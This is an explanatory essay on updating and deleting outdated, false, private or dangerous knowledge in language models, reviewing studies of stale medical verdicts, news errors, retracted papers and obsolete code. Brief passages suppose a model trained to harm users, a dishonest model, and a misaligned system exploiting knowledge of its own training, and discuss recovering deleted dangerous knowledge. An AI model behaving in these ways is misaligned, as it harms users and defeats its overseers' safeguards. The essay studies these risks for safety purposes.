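# Why updating and deleting outdated or false knowledge in language models matters for alignment and safety

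## What does it mean to update or delete what a language model knows?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text one small piece at a time. Some of what it learns is outdated, some was never true, and some is true but could be misused. *Knowledge editing* means changing a chosen fact in a trained model to a new value without retraining the whole model. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer influences it, without putting a new value in its place. Computer scientists developed both methods for legal and practical reasons. More recently, some researchers have argued that they also make AI systems safer and better aligned, meaning more likely to behave as people intend.

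### How facts get into a model

Language models are trained to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in trillions of words of text. The training program computes a probability for every possible next token, compares this prediction with the real text, and adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the real continuation becomes slightly more probable. Nobody enters facts directly, but because "The capital of France is Paris" occurs in many documents, training adjusts the weights to make "Paris" a likely continuation of "The capital of France is". A model's *stored knowledge* is whatever it can state or use from its weights alone, without a document or search result.

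Unlike a database, which has a row for France that a clerk can find and correct, a language model has no single number that stands for the French capital. The weights that help produce "Paris" also help produce countless other words. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reviews research showing that larger models recall facts better and that models recall a fact better the more often it occurs in the training text, so they recall rare facts poorly. Even frequent repetition doesn't guarantee that a model will retain a fact. *LMEnt* (2025) shows that models gain and lose facts throughout training, including some lost facts that had occurred more than a thousand times within one stretch of it.

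*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) gives evidence that a language model differs from a set of records, because its ability to retrieve a fact depends partly on the format of the question. The researchers followed 230 simple facts, such as capitals and official languages, through the training of an open model, OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including open, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If each fact were stored in one place in the weights, a model that could retrieve it in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the cases that tested this, the model still could not retrieve the fact at the point in training when it should have been able to. In related models, the researchers also found small groups of components on which one fact in one format depended. In a representative set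 of results, on official languages, switching off such a group cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews studies that place factual associations largely in one type of layer, the MLP layers, and some editing methods rely on this finding. The review also notes that further training on "A is B" does not teach a model that B is A. So a correction can work in one wording and fail in another, and Elhelo and colleagues warn that an edit or deletion aimed at one question format may not change the model's answers in others.

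A model's stored knowledge also has an end date, called the *training cutoff*, after which the training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic separately lists a "reliable" cutoff, up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, although Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data up to July 2025. Presumably people keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so the training data contain less about the last months before any cutoff.

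Developers rarely update a released model's knowledge cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains that further training is often impractical for a large model and can damage what it has already learned, so developers mostly add new facts in the next version. Until then, they can at least have the model account for the age of its knowledge when it answers. Anthropic's standing instructions for one model, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), tell it to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking to someone from the present day.

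### Four kinds of unwanted knowledge

An *outdated fact* is a statement that was true, or the best available judgement, when someone wrote it but no longer is. *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a virtual assistant that relies on COVID-19 guidelines from before 2022 and might suggest unsafe practices to patients. Programming has many such cases, because software libraries replace old commands with new ones. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 145 of these replacements in eight Python libraries. A model can keep suggesting an old command even when the change came well before its training cutoff, because training data mix code from many versions of a library and the model can learn both commands.

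A *false fact* was wrong when the model learned it, whether through error, fraud or deliberate planting. One example, which Zhang and colleagues also mention, is misinformation about COVID-19 treatments. Adding a date is enough to make an outdated statement true, and a programmer who maintains an old system still needs the old command, but a date can't correct a false statement. However, if every trace of a bogus cure is deleted, the model can't easily warn a patient against it.

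Other unwanted knowledge is true. Some of it is private, such as an obscure person's address, an example Ken Liu (2024) uses in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*. Some of it is dangerous, such as the steps for synthesising a chemical weapon. Much dangerous knowledge is *dual-use knowledge*, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removing it can also remove the benefits. Private and dangerous facts are a problem because they are accurate, so a developer cannot correct them and can only remove or withhold them.

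The case for revising what language models know mainly concerns outdated and false facts. Private and dangerous knowledge is also relevant because engineers use the same tools on it, and because much of what researchers have learned about deletion comes from trying to remove it.

### Updating, deleting and forgetting

*Updating* replaces a stored fact with a newer or truer one, usually by knowledge editing. *Deleting* removes the fact by unlearning. Liu and colleagues express the difference in probabilities. Editing raises P(new | *x*), the probability that the model continues a text *x* with the approved new content. Unlearning lowers P(old | *x*), ideally to zero, and does not specify what the model should write instead.

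They illustrate this with a piece of code that has to check whether an object is close enough to its goal. Of five continuations from the same model, one used a retired command, one used the official replacement, and three used other commands. Editing would push the model towards the official replacement. Unlearning would only rule out the retired command, which suits programming, where several answers may be acceptable. Unlearning is risky when a question has only one right answer. The probabilities of all possible continuations sum to one, so lowering P(old | *x*) makes other answers more likely, whether or not they are true.

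"Forgetting" can mean the intended result of a deletion or the unintended loss of other knowledge during an update. The second kind is called *accidental forgetting*, or catastrophic forgetting in the technical literature. It happens because facts are stored in shared weights, so changing those weights can disturb anything else that depends on them. Many methods therefore use two sets of examples: a *forget set*, whose influence should be removed, and a *retain set*, whose influence should be preserved. Zhang and colleagues treat updating as three jobs at once: learning the new knowledge, unlearning the old and preserving the rest. In their experiments, the first two often interfered with each other. When the old and new statements concerned the same topic, suppressing the old one tended to work against teaching the new one.

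### The ideal: a model that never saw the data

Researchers judge deletion against a hypothetical model, the one that the developer would have got by leaving the forget set out of training from the start. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definition. Let *D* be all the training data, *F* the forget set, and *R* the retain set, here everything in *D* except *F*. A deletion succeeds if

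Distance( Unlearn( Train(*D*), *F* ), Train(*R*) ) ≤ τ

The formula means that applying the deletion method to the model trained on everything should produce a model that differs from one trained on the retain set alone by no more than a small tolerance τ. In exact unlearning, the two do not differ at all. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data produce different models, so the formula strictly compares the distributions of models that each procedure might produce. The distance can be measured between the models' weights or between their answers. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses answers, so a method should find, among all the patterns of answers it can reach, the one closest to the retrained model's.

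Under this standard, the changed model can still answer some questions about the forget set correctly, because the retrained model would infer some of the answers from other material. A model that refuses all such questions would get a perfect score on a test that only counts missing answers, but it would still be far from matching the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match the retrained model, and to call the others suppression, editing or refusal. Most of the literature uses the word more loosely.

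Retraining a model without the unwanted data would solve the problem, but developers can rarely afford to do it for a few facts. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, one of the small models in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, and nearly all of that training would have to be repeated for each deletion. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) call complete retraining generally infeasible at such a scale. They add that outside auditors cannot use it as a check because they have no access to proprietary training data. Finding the unwanted material is also difficult. Ken Liu gives the example of looking for every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. He also suggests that a company could collect deletion requests and handle them together when it next retrains, which spreads the cost but leaves the unwanted knowledge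 in place until then.

The ideal is harder to apply to facts than to documents. "Biden is the US president", another of his examples, appears in news articles, books and casual messages, and nobody can list every passage that taught it to the model. The boundaries of a fact are also unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Somebody has to decide this without help from the formula.

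The formula also does not require the model's knowledge to be true. A model retrained without the old COVID-19 guidelines does not necessarily contain the current ones. For dangerous knowledge, the formula may even be too lenient. Barez and colleagues ask that the changed system no longer exhibit or retain the unwanted knowledge, and they warn that a model may reconstruct it from harmless pieces. A model retrained without the dangerous data would satisfy the formula but might still be able to do this.

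### Three places to make a fix

Editing and unlearning usually change a model's weights. Developers can also change what a user reads by adjusting the model's input or checking its output.

In its own apps, Anthropic corrects some facts through a long set of instructions that precedes every conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) directs the model to recommend the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of NEDA's, which no longer operates, and describes some events from after the model's cutoff. These instructions override what the model learned without changing its weights. They also bar the model from giving a dose of a children's over-the-counter medicine from memory if it cannot find the product's label. *Retrieval* extends this approach to large collections of documents, giving the model text from them at the time of the question so that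 it need not rely on stored knowledge.

Liu and colleagues describe a tool that checks a model's output mechanically by scanning its code for retired commands. When it finds one, it discards what follows, inserts the current command and has the model continue from there. This takes time and computation, and the outdated knowledge remains in the weights. A filter can also act before the model answers. For example, Anthropic redirects queries on some risky topics from its Fable models to the less capable Opus 5, and says that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

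Changing a model's weights does not always remove knowledge. Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", for example, which alters the weights but may leave the fact recoverable. Ren and colleagues therefore sort methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or suppress it, whatever part of the system they change. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain at length in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact removed from the weights may survive elsewhere in a product, such as in a document store, a cache or an AI agent's saved memory, and return from there. Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. A privacy law may require real removal, whereas a clinic that wants its assistant to stop reciting old guidelines may need only suppression.

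### From privacy duty to safety claim

Deletion began as a legal obligation under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Google could meet such requests by removing links from its search index, but a neural network has no such index. According to Ken Liu, early research on unlearning was mainly a response to that difficulty. Editing, by contrast, was a way to maintain models by correcting inaccuracies and adding new knowledge without the expense of full retraining.

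Between 2023 and 2025, researchers added safety to these motives. In May 2024 Liu listed private data, stale knowledge, copyrighted material, unsafe content, dangerous capabilities and misinformation as things people might want to edit out of a model. He distinguished returning data to its owners from correcting a faulty model, and thought that correction could do without formal guarantees because people readily deploy models they consider safe enough. Qiu and colleagues divided alignment into steering a model towards helpful answers and preventing undesirable ones, and held that unlearning serves the second purpose. Barez and colleagues surveyed more ambitious uses, such as removing a model's knowledge of its own training so that a misaligned system could not exploit it. But they argued that value alignment emerges from a model's broader knowledge and capabilities, so removing selected pieces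 cannot reliably change it.

Wrong facts play a surprisingly small part in these arguments about alignment. The examples that Qiu and colleagues give for the negative side are social bias, copyrighted content and leaks of sensitive information. Barez and colleagues write mostly about knowledge that is dangerous because it is correct. An argument that works for a weapon recipe does not automatically work for an obsolete medical guideline, and the safety case for revising what models know is really three claims, which need different evidence:

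1. **Revising knowledge reduces harm from errors.** For this to hold, models must give wrong facts to people who act on them, and a correction must reach the answers those people receive.
2. **Revising knowledge makes models better aligned.** This needs a link between the facts in a model and the way it behaves. A model with perfectly current facts could still deceive its users, and a model full of stale ones could still follow their intentions faithfully.
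3. **Deleting knowledge keeps dangerous information out of reach.** Here the deletion has to withstand people who are working to get the information back, including people who can train the model further.

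## How much outdated and false knowledge do models hold, and what harm does it do?

The harm that revising a model's knowledge could prevent depends first on how many of its wrong answers come from its weights. Medicine offers the clearest test, because medical advice changes and reviewers publish dated records of the changes. In most other fields, researchers have tested finished products that can search the web, so their results show how often answers are wrong but rarely whether the errors came from the model's weights.

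### Medical verdicts that changed

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which assess the combined evidence on a medical question, and updates many of them as new evidence arrives. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 to test the knowledge stored in language models. A small OpenAI model rewrote each review's objective as a question and reduced its conclusion to one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked a random sample of 100 and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

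Most of the reviews had only one version, but 1,535 questions had at least two, and for 512 of those the verdict changed. The annotators checked the verdicts for all 512 by hand. In 2011, for example, a review of long-term antibiotics for children with recurrent urinary infections found that large studies were still needed to show whether the drugs worked. By 2019 the reviewers had concluded that the drugs may reduce repeat infections, although the benefit may be small and has to be weighed against antibiotic resistance, so the verdict changed from "not enough information" to "supported".

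The researchers asked eight models the questions without giving them any documents, so the models had to answer from their weights. For the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed, they scored the answers against both the outdated verdicts and the latest ones. They used the F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it gives a verdict with what share of the cases with that verdict it finds. They averaged F1 over the three verdicts, and a perfect score is 100.

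| Model | Answers that gave the outdated verdict | Score against outdated verdicts | Score against latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
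| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |

Vladika and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that all eight models consistently rely on outdated knowledge. A model choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would give the outdated one about 33% of the time, and Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 fell slightly below that. The standard error on 512 questions is about two percentage points, so only DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Mistral clearly exceeded random guessing. Random guessing would also score about 33 against either the old or the new verdicts, and no model reached 37 on either, so the models had little reliable knowledge of the old or new answers to these questions.

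A model could also produce such percentages by favouring one verdict. The outdated verdict was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions, so a model that always gave this answer would match the outdated verdict 46% of the time. A model that always answered "supported" would match the outdated verdict 30% of the time and the latest one 43% of the time. Part of the difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may therefore come from how cautiously they answer, not from how old their knowledge is. Vladika and colleagues accept that their measure is imperfect, since a model can also misunderstand a question. They read many of the models' explanations and report that references to old research were the most common reason for a wrong verdict.

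The full set of questions provides stronger evidence. Five models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. Guessing doesn't easily explain this, because it should work about as well on new questions as on old ones. The researchers put the models' training cutoffs in 2023, which could explain lower scores for 2023 and 2024 but not for the preceding years. The decline is still only indirect evidence of outdated facts. Most of the reviews never had a second version, so a model may score low on recent questions because it knows too little about recent research, rather than because it holds an older answer.

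The harm also depends on what the outdated answer is. The most common change in the data was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. In such a case, a patient who gets the outdated answer is told that nobody knows whether a treatment works, though reviewers have since found out. The patient might miss a useful treatment or try a useless one. That is harmful, but it is a different error from recommending a treatment that doctors have abandoned.

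### Why old findings persist

Vladika and colleagues suspect that models absorb old findings more strongly because the internet repeats them more often. They could examine this only for OLMo 2, because its developers publish its training data, which contains about three trillion tokens. A search for the name of Cochrane's journal in the data returned 144,493 matches. They then counted how often each tested review's title appeared, and the average fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Older reviews have had more time to spread through websites, news reports and later studies.

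Since repetition strengthens recall, an old finding could outweigh its replacement even when the training data include both. A later training cutoff would then help less than one might expect, because the old finding would have been repeated for years before the new one appeared.

Other results in the same study do not fit this explanation well. OLMo 2, the model whose data demonstrably favour old reviews, gave the smallest share of outdated answers and scored better against the latest verdicts than against the old ones. The gap was even larger for Llama 3.3. The researchers suggest that its developer, Meta, may have used better data or given recent text more weight, but Meta has not published enough about the data for others to check.

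Training general models further on biomedical papers did not solve the problem either. PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral were trained this way, and according to Vladika and colleagues, the papers included all the Cochrane reviews in the test. Both models still scored slightly better against the outdated verdicts than against the current ones. Both mentioned Cochrane in more than 2,000 of their 16,501 answers, while GPT-4o did so in two. A collection of papers contains both old and new versions of a review, and a model can learn to cite Cochrane without learning which version is current.

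### Guidance on COVID-19

Models do much better on a change that received wide attention. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tests models on 363 automatically generated multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guidelines. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, whose training data extend past June 2023, all scored above 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data end before then, scored much lower.

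The study attributes the improvement to newer training data and not just to model size, but its design can't fully separate the two because the newer models differ from the older ones in much more than their cutoffs. LLaMA-3.3-70B, for example, is over five times the size of LLaMA-2-13B. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, once with text from after the change and once without it, but few researchers can afford this.

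Both studies tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which scored above 90% on the changed COVID-19 advice but no better than chance on the changed Cochrane verdicts. The question format may explain some of the gap, because choosing among specific treatments is easier than judging whether a body of evidence is sufficient. The amount of text probably matters too. Doctors, journalists and health agencies wrote far more about COVID-19 treatment than about a revised review of antibiotics for children's urinary infections. If so, ordinary training already updates well-known facts, and the remaining errors are mostly about obscure ones. Those errors are harder for developers to notice and list, and therefore harder to edit.

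Both tests are out of date. The newest model in the Cochrane study is from January 2025, and the newest in the COVID-19 study is GPT-5, from August 2025. Most measurements of 2026 products come from fact-checkers and journalists, who test what users see.

### Retracted research

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its endorsement because of fraud or serious error. Copies of the paper stay online, and so do the articles that cited it before the retraction, so a model can learn the paper's findings from hundreds of documents and the retraction from only a few.

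Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested how nine free AI tools handled 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). Ten were the most cited on a list kept by Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions, and the other five had been retracted very recently. For each paper, they asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles on it, and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. They counted a tool as handling a paper correctly only if it got all five answers right.

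| Tool | Papers handled fully correctly, out of 15 | Papers that topic overviews included without a warning, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three tools at the bottom are products built for researchers, the users most likely to rely on a cited paper. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong, and one wrong answer out of five failed the whole set. The overviews show the danger better, because a person exploring a topic doesn't usually ask whether each paper has been retracted. Depending on the tool, between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers appeared in the overviews without a warning. Fifteen papers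 are too few to rank the tools reliably, and ChatGPT 4 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to choose the search keywords.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes two further experiments from 2025. In one, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications: 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 works by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. A reader who trusted these answers would have relied on many retracted papers and rejected some valid ones. The models may have learned that Boldt's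 work is suspect without learning which papers the journals withdrew.

Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 articles that journals had retracted or that other researchers had publicly questioned. They submitted each article 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a concern, and some presented retracted findings as true. The researchers didn't ask whether the articles had been retracted or questioned, so the model may have had a record of the retractions and not mentioned it.

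### News and current affairs

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is the largest audit of news answers. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. These problems included more than false statements. Poor sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim, affected 31% of answers, and significant inaccuracy affected 20%.

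Outdated information was among the most common kinds of inaccuracy. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. ChatGPT called Olaf Scholz the chancellor of Germany after he had left office. When asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 BBC article. Excluding sourcing problems, significant problems were most common in answers about fast-moving events, such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, where 47% of answers had them. They were less common for simple questions with stable answers, such as how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup, at 9%.

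Answers improved between the BBC's earlier test in December 2024 and this one. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini accounted for much of the gain in accuracy. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times, did not become more accurate.

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how chatbots and search engines respond to false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*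 (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and repeated them less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also found errors about breaking news. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims they were about to check, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most concerned pictures and videos. For example, several models accepted an AI-generated image of a broken aircraft window as real, and Grok identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. The charity doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel. OpenAI also said that this channel differs from the ChatGPT most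 people use, and that links to social media posts are a poor substitute for the original images.

Chatbots seem to make fewer errors about public information that changes more slowly. For a later report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Those rules are correct where they apply, so replacing them with the rules for another part would only make the answers wrong somewhere else.

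### Stored errors and bad search results

None of these tests of finished products can reliably distinguish an error in the weights from a failure of search. A chatbot that names the wrong pope may have answered from stored knowledge, found an old page, or found a current page and misread it. In the broadcasters' audit, Copilot's Oxford vaccine trial came from an old source. Gemini described Donald Trump's second election victory as a possibility months after it happened, while citing a White House page with the correct information. Gemini may have relied on stored knowledge instead of the page, but the audit could not establish that from the outside.

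Full Fact's procedure comes closer to separating the causes, because its reporters repeated some questions after publishing their fact checks. All the models that had misjudged the aircraft picture corrected their answers, often citing Full Fact. Developers very probably did not retrain several models within days, so the corrections presumably came through search. However, two Gemini models still called a fake image of the Earth real after Full Fact had published an article debunking it. Grok corrected an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor, an error that may well come from outdated information in its weights.

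Many of the errors Full Fact found have little to do with stored facts. A model that mistakes a video of a fire in Glasgow for one of a fire in Tel Aviv has misidentified the video, and none of its stored knowledge needs correcting. Breaking news is also too recent to be stored in the weights. A model whose training data ended in the spring of 2026 could not have stored anything about an attack on a monastery that June, so it could only answer correctly by searching or by treating the question as doubtful.

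Search can increase the number of false answers because models answer questions they would otherwise decline. The EBU and BBC cite a NewsGuard study in which chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions about the news in August 2024 and none a year later, after their makers had added live search. NewsGuard linked this change to an increase in false information over the same period.

Measuring stored errors would require asking the same model the same questions with search on, with search off, and with a correct document supplied. Vladika and colleagues turned search off, so their study matters even though its headline figure is weak. Broadcasters and fact-checkers reasonably test the complete product, since that is what people use, but their error rates set only an upper limit on how many errors better stored knowledge could fix.

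### False statements about people

Private individuals can easily recognise errors about themselves, and European law gives them a claim against the company. The General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (Article 16), as well as the right to erasure.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT had begun searching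 the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the system.

That argument holds only if the model stores a false fact that can be deleted. Probably no document ever accused Holmen of murder. The model more likely combined a few details about him with the typical content of crime reports, in which case it stored no false fact about him before someone asked. Knowledge editing could still teach it a true statement about Holmen, but unlearning would have no source document to put in the forget set. The model could also invent a different crime for another name in the same way.

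An earlier noyb complaint, filed with the Austrian authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person only by also blocking other information about him. Blocking does not correct the error, so complying with the right to correction would require something close to a reliable knowledge edit.

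### Obsolete code

Outdated knowledge is easier to isolate in programming, because software libraries document which commands they have retired and what replaced them. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 28,125 pieces of unfinished Python code. All seven sometimes completed the code with a retired command, and they did so far more often when the surrounding code was written in the old style.

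This second result makes it harder to tell whether a model's knowledge is outdated. A model that continues old code with an old command may be matching the surrounding code, and it may write the current command in a new file.

Outdated code suggestions usually do limited harm because programmers get quick feedback. A retired command often triggers a warning, and once the library has removed it, the program stops with an error. The risk is more serious when developers retired a command because it was unsafe. It may still run normally, so the programmer has no reason to look at it again until somebody exploits the weakness. Similarly, a patient who receives an old treatment recommendation can't tell from the answer that it is outdated.

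### False claims in the prompt

A model can also pass on a falsehood it never learned. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the Mount Sinai hospital group's account of a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes a test of nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The researchers took real hospital discharge notes and added one fabricated recommendation to each. They also used common health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians, and varied the wording from neutral to emotional or leading. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance.

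The model received the false claim in the text of the discharge notes. Even if developers removed every false statement from the weights, the next note could still contain a new one. Correct stored knowledge helps, since a model needs some idea of the proper treatment to recognise a bad recommendation, but the models may well have had that knowledge and failed to apply it. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said that for these models the style of a claim matters more than whether it is correct. If he is right, the remedy is to make models check what they read against what they know, which means changing their behaviour rather than their stored facts.

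The Reddit myths are less clear-cut. They were also in the prompt, but a myth that is common on Reddit is probably common in training data too, so a model may have learned the falsehood in training as well as reading it in the prompt. Mount Sinai's account gives no overall error rate and no separate rates for the three kinds of material, so someone deciding whether to edit a model can't compare them.

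### From wrong answers to injuries

People see more and more of these answers and often believe them. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from the 7% that the EBU and BBC quote for the year before. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

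The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models on questions about public services and found that their reliability was extremely variable, with a long tail of poor answers. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports, from the same research, that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, either overlooking signs of an error or assuming that the system knows better than they do. Some people have probably missed a benefit, paid the wrong tax or taken the wrong medicine because of an outdated answer.

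No one knows how many have done so. Vladika and colleagues compared models' answers with reviews, Labenbacher and colleagues compared them with a list of retractions, and the broadcasters had journalists mark them. None of these studies followed users to find out what happened next. Counting injuries would require a record of the conversation, evidence that the person acted on it, and a way to exclude other causes, such as a bad search result or a false claim in the person's own question. Companies hold the conversations and hospitals hold the medical records, and neither normally sees the other's. Without that link, a developer can show that an edit corrected a wrong answer, but can only estimate how much harm it prevented.

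## Is a mistaken model a misaligned one?

### Truth, honesty and aims

Until the early 1980s, doctors commonly gave aspirin to children with a fever. Researchers then linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver, and health authorities now warn against giving it to feverish children. A language model whose training data ended in 1975 might still recommend aspirin to a parent who asks what to give a six-year-old with a fever. That advice would be dangerous, even though the model would be answering as helpfully as its stored knowledge allows.

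A model is *truthful* if what it says is true, and *honest* if it says what it believes. "Belief" here means the answer that a model's stored knowledge favours, which researchers estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to different answers and from patterns in its internal activity. The 1975 model is honest but not truthful. If the same model warned against aspirin to keep the child from getting any treatment, its answer would be dishonest, and true only by accident.

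Now suppose another model has the same 1975 knowledge, but its training has made it prone to harming the people it talks to. A developer edits both models to associate aspirin with Reye's syndrome. The well-meaning model then gives the next parent safe advice, but the harmful model still tends to do harm and now has accurate information about how to do it.

Whether the well-meaning model was misaligned before the edit depends partly on the definition of alignment. If alignment means behaving as people intend, the model was misaligned, since no parent intends to endanger a child. Every useful correction then improves alignment by definition. Most experimenters use a narrower definition. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical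 acts. By that standard, the 1975 model was wrong but not misaligned, and whether wrong facts and bad conduct are related is an open question. They might be, because the same weights produce both, and training that changes one can affect the other.

### The mushroom argument

The 2023 essay *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* argues that editing facts is not an adequate way to align a model. In its example, developers want to stop a chatbot from telling users where to find poisonous mushrooms. Popular editing methods at the time treated a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). The developers therefore compile a long list of triples covering the poisonous species, their habitats and the regions where they grow. They replace the object in each triple with a random one of the same type from outside the list, which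 leaves the model with meaningless associations for poisonous species such as the death cap.

The essay grants that these edits succeed but gives several reasons the plan would still fail. One is that nobody could list every association that needs editing. Missing a single one might let the knowledge leak out, and the Wikipedia page for the death cap alone contains many. This objection is sound for dangerous knowledge, where the developer has to find everything, but weaker for correcting a mistake. To stop a model from recommending aspirin to children, a developer only has to change one fact and whatever follows from it.

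The model can also pick the knowledge up again during a conversation, if a user mentions that some mushrooms are poisonous or pastes in a document about them. But someone who already has a field guide to poisonous mushrooms needs the model less. The same ability is useful when the model's facts are outdated, and retrieval depends on it.

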